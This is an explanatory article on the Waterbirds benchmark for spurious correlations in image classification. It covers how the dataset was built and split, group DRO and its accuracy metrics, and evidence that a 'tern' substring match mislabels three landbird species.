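# The Waterbirds dataset: how it was built and what is wrong with it

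## The question Waterbirds was built to test

Machine-learning researchers use the Waterbirds image dataset to test whether an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes) recognizes an object or only the scenery behind it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) as one of three test cases for a training method. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The landscape matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, but carries no information about the bird in the test pictures.

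### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of example photographs. It can use any pattern in the pixels that improves the match. Most photographs of ducks show water and most photographs of woodpeckers show trees, so a large flat area of blue is a fairly good sign of a duck. The blue area is probably also easier to learn than the shape of a bill, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, that ordinary training favours the easier of two features when both predict the label. A classifier that relies on the blue area works well on photographs of ducks on water but poorly on photographs of ducks on a lawn.

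Cows are the usual example of how an image classifier can rely on the background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial tagging service a picture of cows on an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the experimenters deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

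The usual way of testing a classifier does not catch this. Researchers normally split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so any regularity in the first is also in the second. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with drawings of stars and moons. In the training set, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network does very well on new drawings with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions no longer follow the pattern. It had learned to classify by location and ignore shape, which the first test could not reveal because both rules give the same answers on those drawings.

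### Why ordinary photographs cannot settle the matter

To show that the background caused an error, one needs two pictures that differ only in the background, such as the same albatross in the same pose and light, once at sea and once in a bamboo forest. Nobody has such a pair of photographs. Photographs of seabirds in woodland are rare, and the few that exist will also differ from the usual ones in distance, lighting and posture.

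Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on real pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The classifier was trained on pictures from ten locations. It got 19% of new pictures from those locations wrong, and 41% of pictures from nine other locations, even though the animals were of the same kinds. But a new location also brings a new camera angle and different light. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the error still more than doubled, from 8% at the original locations to 20% at the new ones. So the scenery may explain only part of the increase in error, and there is no way to tell from these pictures how large that part is.

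Composite pictures avoid this problem. A researcher can cut out an animal and paste it onto any background, so the background varies independently of the animal. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020), which appeared a few months after Waterbirds, did this with nine broad classes from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. It compared objects on backgrounds from their own class with objects on backgrounds from a random class. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on the random-class backgrounds for networks already trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained on the nine classes alone. Newer models have the same weakness. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 of them, including models trained on text and images together, and found accuracy roughly 9 to 19 points lower on the worst-matched backgrounds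 than on the best-matched ones.

But composites have their own problems. Cutting and pasting leaves marks, and a borrowed background may contain things the researcher did not want. Xiao and colleagues pasted the objects in both arms of their comparison so that both would have the marks of pasting. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for programs that locate objects in pictures, uses only backgrounds that contain no detectable object, so whatever the program finds must be the object the researchers put there. Two of the faults in Waterbirds are of this kind.

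### Spurious correlations and groups

Machine-learning researchers call the link between blue water and ducks a *spurious correlation*, meaning that the input feature and the label are linked in the training data but not in general. Statisticians use the term more strictly, for a non-causal correlation that comes from chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers tended to ask more practical questions, such as whether the feature is relevant to the task or whether a person would use it.

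Real ducks do live on water, so a lake in the background is good evidence for identifying a bird. Whether a classifier should use that evidence depends on its purpose. Waterbirds defines the correct label by the bird alone, and its test set is built so that classifying by background is wrong half the time.

In this literature, a *group* is a set of pictures that share a label and a value of the unwanted feature. Waterbirds has two labels (waterbird, landbird) and two backgrounds (water, land), so it has four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water follow the correlation. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land break it, and are called *minority groups* because they are rare in the training set.

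Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the classifier is on one picture, and ERM looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all *n* training pictures as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where *x* is a picture and *y* its label. Every picture counts once, so a group counts in proportion to its size. If one group has 700 pictures and another has 15, a given improvement in the small group's average loss is worth about a forty-seventh as much to ERM as the same improvement in the large one.

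Average accuracy has the same property, and an invented example shows what it can hide. Suppose we test three classifiers on 1,000 photographs with the same lopsided proportions as the training set. The first uses only the background, labeling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. The entries are numbers of correct answers.

| Group | Photographs | Background rule | Classifier A | Classifier B |
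|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 700 (100%) | 693 (99%) | 672 (96%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 250 | 250 (100%) | 240 (96%) | 230 (92%) |
| Landbirds on water | 35 | 0 (0%) | 28 (80%) | 31 (89%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 15 | 0 (0%) | 6 (40%) | 13 (87%) |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 950 (95.0%) | 967 (96.7%) | 946 (94.6%) |

By the bottom row, A is the best of the three and B is the worst, slightly worse even than the rule that ignores the bird. But A gets most waterbirds on land wrong, and B is the only one that does well on all four groups. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group a classifier does worst on, is 0% for the background rule, 40% for A and 87% for B. Sagawa and colleagues report a similar pattern for a standard ERM network on Waterbirds, with an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

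### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, makes the worst group the target of training. It looks for the minimum, over all models, of the maximum, over the groups *g*, of the expected loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of pictures in group *g*. The name comes from the idea that the classifier may later meet the groups in any proportions whatever. Its loss on any such mixture is a weighted average of its losses on the groups, and a weighted average is never larger than its largest member, so protection against every mixture amounts to protection against the single worst group. The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues devised keeps a running weight for each group. At each step it picks a group at random, draws a picture from it, raises the group's weight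 by more the higher the loss on that picture, and then corrects the parameters in proportion to the weight. Groups that the model handles badly thus come to dominate the corrections. The objective itself was older: they credit Hu and colleagues (2018) and Oren and colleagues (2019) with earlier uses of it, for shifts in labels and in data sources.

This method requires group labels for the training pictures, because it takes the maximum over the losses of the separate groups. For Waterbirds, that means recording whether each picture's background is land or water, in addition to the bird's class. The finished classifier can classify new pictures without group labels, but measuring its worst-group accuracy requires them. Ye and colleagues call the availability of group labels in training a strong assumption. For most photo collections it surely is, because somebody would have to guess in advance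 which feature will cause trouble and then label it in every picture. For Waterbirds the labels took no extra work, since the makers chose every background. Other researchers have used the dataset to develop methods that don't need group labels for the training set, including *Just Train Twice* (2021).

### What the makers wanted it for

Sagawa, Koh and Percy Liang were at Stanford University and Tatsunori Hashimoto was at Microsoft when they wrote the paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. They studied a way in which group DRO fails. Modern neural networks have so many parameters that they can fit every training example, including the rare ones. A network that does this has a loss close to zero in every group, so it nearly minimizes both the average objective and the worst-group objective. On new examples, however, it does well on the common groups and badly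 on a rare one. On one of their three tasks, group DRO with standard settings reached the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM, 41.1%.

Their proposed remedy was regularization, a general term for measures that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. They tried penalizing large parameter values much more strongly than is customary, and they tried ending training early. Group DRO combined with either method improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points across the three tasks. This was somewhat surprising at the time, because large networks seemed to need little regularization to do well on average.

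Waterbirds was one of those tasks. Another used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the classifier has to tell blond hair from dark and the unwanted feature is gender. The third used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The unwanted feature there is the presence of words such as "never", which are strongly associated with contradiction. CelebA and MultiNLI already existed, but the researchers assembled Waterbirds themselves. It was the smallest of the three, with 4,795 training examples, compared with 162,770 for CelebA and 206,175 for MultiNLI.

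The researchers built Waterbirds because they needed an image task with one known spurious correlation, strong enough to separate two training objectives. The dataset was not the main subject of their paper. The abstract mentions only "two image tasks", the main text introduces Waterbirds in a single paragraph, and the construction details are in an appendix. Some flaws in the data are tolerable for that purpose, at least when methods differ by tens of points, but they are less tolerable when methods differ by a point or two.

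Later researchers have relied on the dataset more heavily than that. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) called it the most widely used dataset for work on this kind of problem, but pointed out that real photographs contain several misleading cues at once and Waterbirds tests only one. *SpurLens* (2025) used it to test language models that accept images, and every model examined was less accurate when the background was misleading. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses it to evaluate a method for choosing training data. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses it to test a simulated licensing market in which developers must give a regulator statistical evidence that their classifiers do not depend on the background. Four faults in the dataset affect all of these uses: some of the birds have the wrong label, some of the backgrounds contain extra birds, the masks that separate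 each bird from its original photograph let traces of that photograph through, and the rare groups are very small.

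## How the images and splits were made

Waterbirds has one composite image for each of the 11,788 photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which covers 200 bird species. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the species into two classes, cut the bird out of each photograph, and pasted it onto a water or land scene from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of place.

### The list of waterbirds

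CUB records the species of each bird but has no classes for waterbirds and landbirds, so the makers needed a rule. They counted a bird as a waterbird if it belongs to one of 17 kinds, which they listed under two headings:

- Seabirds (11 kinds): albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern.
- Waterfowl (6 kinds): gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon.

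Every other bird in CUB is a landbird. Many entries on the list cover more than one species. For example, CUB's three albatrosses (black-footed, Laysan and sooty) are all waterbirds. The headings are loose by ornithological standards, since guillemots are seabirds, and grebes and loons are not closely related to ducks. This doesn't affect the dataset, because birds under either heading get the same label.

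The rule assigns labels by species, so nobody had to label the pictures one by one. A mistake about one species therefore mislabels all of its photographs, and CUB has about 59 per species. The released labels contain mistakes of this kind, with some landbird species counted as waterbirds.

### Cutting out and pasting

CUB comes with a mask for each photograph, an image that marks which pixels belong to the bird. The makers used these masks to separate the birds from their original surroundings. In its textbook form, this kind of cutting and pasting follows a simple formula:

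$$C(p) = M(p)\,B(p) + \big(1 - M(p)\big)\,S(p)$$

Here *p* is a position in the picture, *B* is the bird photograph, *S* is the new scene, *C* is the composite, and *M* is the mask, which is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The composite has the bird photograph's pixel where the mask is 1 and the scene's pixel where it is 0. A mask with values between 0 and 1 along the outline mixes the two and softens the edge. If the mask also covers a strip of sky next to the bird, that strip is copied into the new picture, and some of the Waterbirds pictures have such remnants.

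The new backgrounds come from four categories in Places. Ocean and natural lake supply the water backgrounds, and bamboo forest and broadleaf forest supply the land backgrounds. "Land" in Waterbirds therefore always means forest. The makers used no categories for fields, deserts, gardens, rivers or marshes. This narrow choice probably makes the two kinds of background easier to tell apart, because a forest tends to fill the frame with green and with vertical trunks, whereas an ocean is mostly flat and blue. Lakes are less clear-cut, since many have trees along the shore. Easily distinguished backgrounds suit a dataset that is meant to lead classifiers to rely on the background. The makers were evidently not aiming for realism. CUB's birds are mostly North American and few of them live in bamboo forests, so even some of the pictures that follow the correlation look odd.

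The paper's appendix describes the pasting in one sentence, which names the masks and the four categories. It does not explain how the makers resized or cropped a scene to fit a bird, whether they softened the bird's outline, or how they chose a scene for each bird. The paper gives the source materials and the proportions, but the image processing is in the script `generate_waterbirds.py`, which Sagawa and colleagues published with the rest of their code. They note that they used the high-resolution training images from Places.

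The finished images vary in width from 121 to 500 pixels, so the makers probably fitted each scene to the bird's original photograph instead of placing the birds on scenes of a standard size. If so, each bird kept its original size and position whatever the new scene contained, and a swimming duck may appear in mid-air among trees.

### Which bird got which background

For the training set, the makers put 95% of the waterbirds on water and the other 5% on land. They treated the landbirds the same way in reverse, with 95% on land and 5% on water. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type are on land and half are on water. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, a paper on a method that works without group labels, list the resulting numbers:

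| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All pictures | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Waterbirds uses CUB's official split into training and test photographs, with a random 20% of the 5,994 training photographs set aside as a validation set. Researchers use the validation set to choose a training method's settings before measuring the result on the test set.

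The three totals add up to 11,788, the number of photographs in CUB, so each bird appears once and on one background only. Pasting the same albatross onto an ocean and into a bamboo forest would have given matched pairs, which ordinary photographs cannot supply. Without such pairs, comparing the two backgrounds in Waterbirds also means comparing different birds. If the makers assigned the backgrounds at random, the differences between the birds should roughly cancel out in large groups, but much less reliably in a group of 56.

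Waterbirds are also less common than landbirds, making up 1,113 of the 4,795 training pictures (23%) and about 22% of the validation and test sets. In the training set, 5% of each type therefore comes to 184 pictures of landbirds on water but only 56 of waterbirds on land.

It also means that the 95% applies only to guessing the background from the type of bird, where it holds for both types. Guessing the bird from the background is more reliable for land than for water. Of the 3,554 training pictures with a land background, 98% show a landbird, whereas only 85% of the 1,241 pictures with a water background show a waterbird.

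A classifier can therefore get waterbirds on land wrong either because it relies on the background, which points strongly to the wrong answer, or because it favours the more common class, so a low score on this group does not by itself prove that it relies on the background. It is better to compare this score with the same classifier's score on waterbirds on water, because a general bias towards "landbird" would lower both scores, but reliance on the background would lower only the score for waterbirds on land.

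In the validation and test sets, each type of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, but each landbird group in the test set is about three and a half times as large as each waterbird group. Descriptions of the dataset sometimes confuse balanced backgrounds with balanced groups. For example, *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) describes both sets as having an equal distribution across the four groups.

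### Why the validation and test sets are balanced

Sagawa and colleagues say they balanced the backgrounds in the validation and test sets because Waterbirds is small, and the rare groups would otherwise have too few pictures for an accurate estimate of performance. If they had kept the 95/5 proportions there, the test set would have about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642, and the validation set about 13 instead of 133. With 13 pictures, one changed answer moves the group's accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

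Sagawa and colleagues could do this only because they made the pictures themselves. Nobody can produce extra photographs of blond men for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Chakraborty and colleagues count only 180 pictures of blond men among the 19,962 in its test set. For MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, Sagawa and colleagues could at least reshuffle the existing examples. They put 50% into training, 20% into validation and 30% into testing, whereas the standard division puts about 90% into training.

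The makers also balanced the validation set so that they could compare ERM, group DRO and reweighting more reliably. Reweighting minimizes an average loss in which the rare groups count for more. Each method has settings to choose, such as the strength of the penalty on large parameter values and when to stop training. In their main comparison, the makers took each network from the point in training where its worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. If that accuracy had been a noisy estimate, the choice of stopping point, and therefore the comparison, would have depended partly on luck.

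They also warn that in a typical application, the validation set would instead be a random part of the available training data, and so just as skewed as the rest. They expect that this would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

The warning is in an appendix, but it deserves more weight. The Waterbirds validation set has 599 pictures from the two minority groups, while the training set has only 240, despite being four times as large. A developer who could collect 133 validation pictures of waterbirds on land could have put some of them in the training set, which would have made the problem much smaller.

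Chakraborty and colleagues describe a later method called DFR, which takes a network after ordinary training and retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from every group. The size of the smallest group limits this set to 56 pictures per group if they come from the training set, or 133 if they come from the validation set. A good score from retraining on the validation set is valid, but a developer whose validation set has only a dozen pictures from the smallest group may not be able to match it.

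### Adjusted average accuracy

The balanced test set complicates the reporting of average accuracy, which usually means accuracy on new examples that resemble the training data. Landbirds on water make up 4% of the training pictures but 39% of the test pictures, so the unweighted share of correct answers on the test set does not measure this.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore calculate the accuracy for each of the four test groups and then average the four figures, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. The result is the *adjusted average accuracy*:

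$$A_{\text{adj}} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, A_g$$

where $A_g$ is the accuracy on group *g* in the test set, $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in that group, and *n* is 4,795. With the actual numbers, this becomes

$$A_{\text{adj}} \approx 0.730\,A_{\text{land/land}} + 0.038\,A_{\text{land/water}} + 0.012\,A_{\text{water/land}} + 0.220\,A_{\text{water/water}}$$

where the first word of each label is the bird and the second is the background.

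The classifier that uses only the background has an adjusted average accuracy of 0.730 + 0.220, or 95.0%. Without the adjustment, it classifies 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of the 5,794 test images correctly, which is exactly 50%. The table compares it with two other imaginary classifiers.

| Classifier | Adjusted average | Plain test accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
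| Always answers "landbird" | 76.8% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Reads only the bird, 90% correct in every group | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The adjusted average ranks the background reader first, ahead of the bird reader, the only classifier in the table that can recognize a bird. Plain test accuracy ranks the bird reader first, but it also puts a program that answers "landbird" for every picture almost 28 points above the background reader, only because the test set has so many landbirds.

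Real networks show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained one network with ERM for a single pass through the data. It had an adjusted average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. They trained another with a version of group DRO that adds a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant that the researcher chooses. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small groups more weight. This network had an adjusted average of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 90.5%. The two averages are nearly identical, and both are below the 95.0% that a program could get from the background alone.

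The adjusted average is still useful for checking how much average accuracy a method loses. Group DRO with the strong penalty on large parameter values but without the extra term had an adjusted average of 96.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points and lowered the adjusted average by 2.9 points. But waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.012, so getting every one of them wrong lowers a classifier's adjusted average by only 1.2 points.

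SpuCo, a software toolkit for research on spurious correlations, also builds test sets with groups of equal size and weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. According to its documentation, a test set with the training proportions might contain no examples from a very rare group.

### Versions in circulation

Most researchers who download Waterbirds get the images its creators made, either directly or through the WILDS software package, which fetches them automatically. The archive, *waterbird_complete95_forest2water2.tar.gz*, is about 490 megabytes. Its name apparently refers to the 95% assignment and to the two forest and two water categories. Code for later methods often depends on this release. The *Just Train Twice* code, for example, looks for a folder of the same name with a metadata file inside.

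Anyone with CUB and Places can also run the script to generate a new copy. Sagawa and colleagues warn that it will differ from their release because of differences in the random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. The validation photographs are chosen at random, and presumably so are the birds that get the unusual background and the scene for each bird. A new copy may well have 56 waterbirds on land in its training set, like the original, but they will probably be different birds on different backgrounds.

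One regenerated copy has 1,200 validation pictures instead of 1,199. Checking the total is a quick way to spot such a copy, but two copies with the same total may still contain different pictures. Anyone who generates their own version should at least mention it in their paper, since having different rare examples to train on could shift the worst-group score.

Another version changes the dataset more deliberately by raising the correlation to 100%, so every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. Alshami and colleagues use it alongside the 95% version and credit it to the work that introduced GALS, a method that guides an image classifier with the output of a second model that takes text prompts. The 95% version has a few hundred exceptions among several thousand training pictures, and having none evidently makes the test much harder. In Alshami and colleagues'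 experiments, ResNet-50, a standard network, had a worst-group accuracy of about 71% after training on the 95% version and 41% after training on the 100% version. For ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer network, the figures were 82% and 40%. The standard deviations were between 2 and 6 points, so the drops are far too large to be noise.

In the 100% version, every waterbird in the training set is on a water background and every landbird is on a land background, so a model can fit the labels equally well by classifying the bird or the background. Group DRO also loses its advantage, because two of the four groups are empty and the other two are the same as the two classes.

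The adjusted average no longer reflects performance on the minority groups, since they now have a weight of zero, and a classifier that uses only the background would score 100%. Alshami and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 69% for ResNet-50 on this version, which is almost certainly a plain average over the test pictures. It is not comparable to the adjusted averages in the original paper.

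Chakraborty and colleagues made a copy of the Waterbirds test set with the backgrounds removed, so that a classifier can use only the bird. TravelingBirds, a separate dataset, uses the same cutting and pasting but keeps all 200 species as classes. Each species has its own randomly selected type of scene in the training set, but the pairing is random in the test set. ConvNeXt-tiny named the right species in 88% of the ordinary CUB test photographs, but in only 60% of the TravelingBirds ones.

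## Landbird species labelled as waterbirds

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) report in *MaskTune* that some landbirds in Waterbirds are labelled "waterbird", which they attribute to similar species names. They found the errors while testing a training method that hides the parts of each image a network relies on most, then trains the network for one more pass. They released a corrected copy of the dataset, but neither the paper nor its code page, *Masktune* by aliasgharkhani, names the species or gives the number of mislabelled images.

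Other evidence suggests that three more landbird species are labelled as waterbirds: the eastern towhee (a large sparrow of thickets), the western meadowlark (a yellow-breasted songbird of open grassland) and the western wood pewee (a small grey flycatcher that hunts from trees). None of them is on the list of waterbirds that Sagawa and colleagues published, so these labels are wrong by the dataset makers' own rule.

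### A search for "tern"

To apply the list, a program has to compare entries such as "gull" and "tern" with CUB's class names. The easy way is to check whether a name contains an entry, ignoring case. With this check, "tern" matches "Common Tern" and "Least Tern", but it also matches any name containing "Eastern" or "Western".

Alavi (2026) states in *Peel, Don't Whack* that the original script does match names in this way, and gives the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee as examples. The same search would also match the eastern towhee, which Alavi does not mention. Alavi matched whole words instead when building a variant of Waterbirds with a second misleading cue.

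Checking CUB's class names by hand gives the same three birds. Twelve of the names contain "tern". Seven of these are terns, and two more, the western gull and western grebe, are also waterbirds. The other three are the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee. The northern flicker and northern waterthrush are not matched, because "northern" doesn't contain "tern". No other entry on the list occurs inside the name of a landbird.

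A later dataset seems to have copied the error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, give a land or water label for every CUB species. They label the eastern towhee as a water bird but the green-tailed towhee as a land bird, and the western wood pewee as a water bird but all seven flycatchers as land birds. Someone who knew the birds or was guessing would be unlikely to pick exactly the three landbirds with "tern" in their names. Wang and colleagues do not say where the labels came from, but they modelled their dataset on Waterbirds, so they probably took them from the Waterbirds release or its script.

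A paper from before *MaskTune* also shows signs of the error. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) counts 36 seabird species in Waterbirds, but the published list covers only 33 in CUB. The list includes "tern" under seabirds, so three false matches for that word would bring the count to 36. This evidence is weaker because the same paper counts nine waterfowl species, while the list covers ten.

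### Checking the count

The group sizes provide a check that does not depend on interpreting the script. All the pictures labelled as waterbirds in the training and validation sets come from CUB's 5,994 official training photographs, which average 29.97 for each of the 200 species. The published list covers 43 species, 33 seabirds and 10 waterfowl, which should supply about 1,289 pictures. The two sets contain 1,379 pictures with the waterbird label, 90 more than expected.

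| Species counted as waterbirds | Expected pictures in training and validation |
|---|---|
| 43 (the published list) | 1,289 |
| 45 | 1,349 |
| 46 | 1,379 |
| 47 | 1,409 |
| Actual number in the release | 1,379 |

The match with 46 species is exact to the nearest photograph, but the calculation assumes that CUB's training photographs are spread evenly over the species, which an average cannot prove. Alavi's count doesn't depend on that assumption. Matching whole words gives 43 species with 2,483 photographs in the whole of CUB, or 21.1%, while the release labels 2,663 photographs as waterbirds, or 22.6%. At about 59 photographs per species, the difference of 180 amounts to three species, so the two that Alavi names could not account for it.

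The counts and names together make it almost certain which three species are involved, though the counts alone are not enough to identify them. Readers can check this in the copy Augustin Godinot uploaded to Hugging Face, which lists each bird's species beside its waterbird or landbird label.

If the three species supply 90 of the 1,379 training and validation pictures and another 90 of the test pictures, the wrong labels should be distributed roughly as follows:

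| Pictures labelled "waterbird" | Total | Expected wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training, on water | 1,057 | 69 |
| Training, on land | 56 | 3 or 4 |
| Validation, on each background | 133 | 9 |
| Test, on each background | 642 | 45 |

The number of mislabelled landbirds among the 56 training pictures of "waterbirds" on land is the least certain, because it depends on which birds the makers happened to put there. It could easily be anywhere from one to seven, and the chance that it is zero is only about 2%.

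### Why these errors differ from random noise

If someone had changed the labels of 180 randomly chosen landbird photographs, most meadowlarks would still have the right label, and a network could fit the few wrong ones only by memorizing individual pictures. It would usually classify new pictures correctly, but would lose a little accuracy where the test labels were wrong.

Every meadowlark in Waterbirds is wrongly labelled as a waterbird, in both the training and test sets. The training set has about 24 of these streaked brown birds, each with a black V on its yellow breast. A network can learn to classify them as waterbirds as easily as it learns any other species, and the test set then counts that answer as correct. The pewee is probably harder to learn because it looks much like several flycatchers that are labelled as landbirds.

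The wrong labels also encourage the network to rely on the background. About 69 of the mislabelled training pictures show a landbird on water with the label "waterbird", so the background predicts the recorded label and the bird does not. Only about 236 training pictures are meant to discourage reliance on the background: 184 landbirds on water that are labelled as landbirds, and about 52 genuine waterbirds on land. For every ten of these, about three mislabelled pictures have the opposite effect.

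A theorem by Alavi shows how much label errors can matter in an extreme case. It concerns a simplified linear classifier with two kinds of input: a core feature, such as the bird, and shortcut features, such as the background. The shortcuts agree with the label in every training example, and the core feature agrees in all but one. If training continues until the classifier separates the classes by the widest possible margin, it gives the core feature zero weight. This is because any weight on the core feature narrows the margin on the one example where it disagrees with the label, whereas the shortcuts classify every example correctly. In Alavi's simulation, one such example among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

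Alavi had automatically edited pictures in mind, where an edit accidentally changes the object but keeps the old label. A mislabelled photograph is mathematically equivalent. The theorem does not apply to standard Waterbirds, because a single genuine example in which the shortcut disagrees with the label is enough to restore some weight to the core feature, and Waterbirds has more than 200. It is more relevant to the 100% version, which has no such examples. If that version inherited the same labels, the background fits its training set perfectly, while a network that recognized every landbird and waterbird correctly would have about 73 training errors. Real networks are not linear, and people rarely train them to the limit the theorem assumes, so this is a reason for caution about the 100% version and not a prediction of its scores.

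### The ceiling on waterbirds on land

The worst group on Waterbirds is often waterbirds on land, but about 45 of its 642 test pictures actually show landbirds. A classifier that correctly identifies the type of every bird will have an accuracy of about 93% (597/642) on this group, because its correct answers on those 45 pictures will count as errors.

The exact ceiling depends on how many of the 90 mislabelled test birds were placed on a land background. If the makers assigned backgrounds at random, the number is very likely between 36 and 54, which puts the ceiling between about 92% and 94%. The waterbirds-on-water group has a similar ceiling for a classifier that recognizes the birds. But a classifier that relies on the background will call the mislabelled birds in that group waterbirds, because they are on water, and be marked correct.

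This ceiling applies only to classifiers that classify the birds correctly. A network that has learned to treat meadowlarks as waterbirds can exceed it, so a score above the ceiling is evidence that a network has learned at least some of the wrong labels. Each of the three species has only about one training picture on land, so the network has to learn the false rule almost entirely from birds on water and then apply it to birds among trees. An ordinary network that relies partly on the background probably gets most of the 45 wrong, because both the bird's appearance and the scene favour "landbird".

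The effect of the wrong labels on a score depends on how high the score is. Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for a standard ERM network. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, the network made about 257 errors, and wrong test labels account for at most 45 of them. Its accuracy on the genuine waterbirds in that group was between 57.0% (if it classified all the mislabelled birds as waterbirds) and 64.5% (if it classified them all as landbirds). Correcting the test labels would not change the conclusion that the network relies on the background.

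Wrong labels matter far more when accuracy is high. Their best group DRO network had a worst-group accuracy of 90.5%, which would be about 61 errors in the same group. As many as 45 of these could be due to wrong labels. The published score is consistent with an accuracy of anywhere from 89.8% to 97.3% on genuine waterbirds on land.

The wrong labels can also give a higher score to the method that is worse at recognizing waterbirds. A network that recognizes 97% of the genuine waterbirds on land and correctly calls all 45 mislabelled birds landbirds would score 90.2%. A network that recognizes only 92% of the genuine waterbirds, but has learned to call all three mislabelled species waterbirds, would score 92.6%.

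About 9 of the 133 validation pictures of waterbirds on land are also mislabelled, so a researcher who stops training at the best worst-group validation score may favour a network that has learned the errors.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) argues that wrong test labels undermine comparisons between models. The researchers used software to flag suspicious labels, then had people review them and choose between the recorded label, the label that a model predicted, both, or neither. This is a reasonable way to find scattered errors, but it would probably miss many of the ones in Waterbirds. A model trained on the dataset may learn that a meadowlark is a waterbird, and its prediction would then match the wrong label, so the software would not flag it. Even on ImageNet, experts judged about 16% of the unflagged pictures they reviewed to be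 mislabelled.

It is also not unusual for an ambiguous name to cause most of a class to be mislabelled. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a review of the animal pictures in ImageNet, found that 12.3% were mislabelled overall, but 92% were mislabelled in the class "kit fox". The kit fox is a species, but most of the pictures showed young foxes of other species, which are also called kits.

### Models that already know the birds

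Most networks tested on Waterbirds learn what a waterbird is from its training labels. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can classify the birds without being trained on those labels. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that asks the model Qwen3-VL-Thinking whether a picture shows a landbird or a waterbird species, and tells it to ignore the background. A model used this way can't learn that the dataset counts meadowlarks as waterbirds. Even if it classifies every species correctly, it loses about seven points on waterbirds on land. A trained network may recover some of those points, so comparing the two on the released labels is unfair to the vision-language model.

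The problem is more serious in WATERBIRD-EDIT, a dataset Wang and colleagues built to study methods for correcting single facts in vision-language models. They asked two models whether the birds in ordinary CUB photographs were land or water birds, kept pictures that the models got wrong, and used the recorded labels to correct them. But some of those labels are wrong. The western meadowlark is a land bird, yet their table lists that answer as a mistake. The selection therefore favours the mislabelled species, and the correction teaches the model something false.

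The size of this effect is uncertain because Wang and colleagues do not break their pictures down by species. Of the 500 pictures in their test set, 208 are labelled "water", and 190 of those have no visible water in the background. CUB contains about 180 photographs of the three species, and few of them are likely to show water, so they could make up a large part of the 190. Gulls and ducks photographed on land must account for some of the rest, since a model that relies on the background would get those wrong too.

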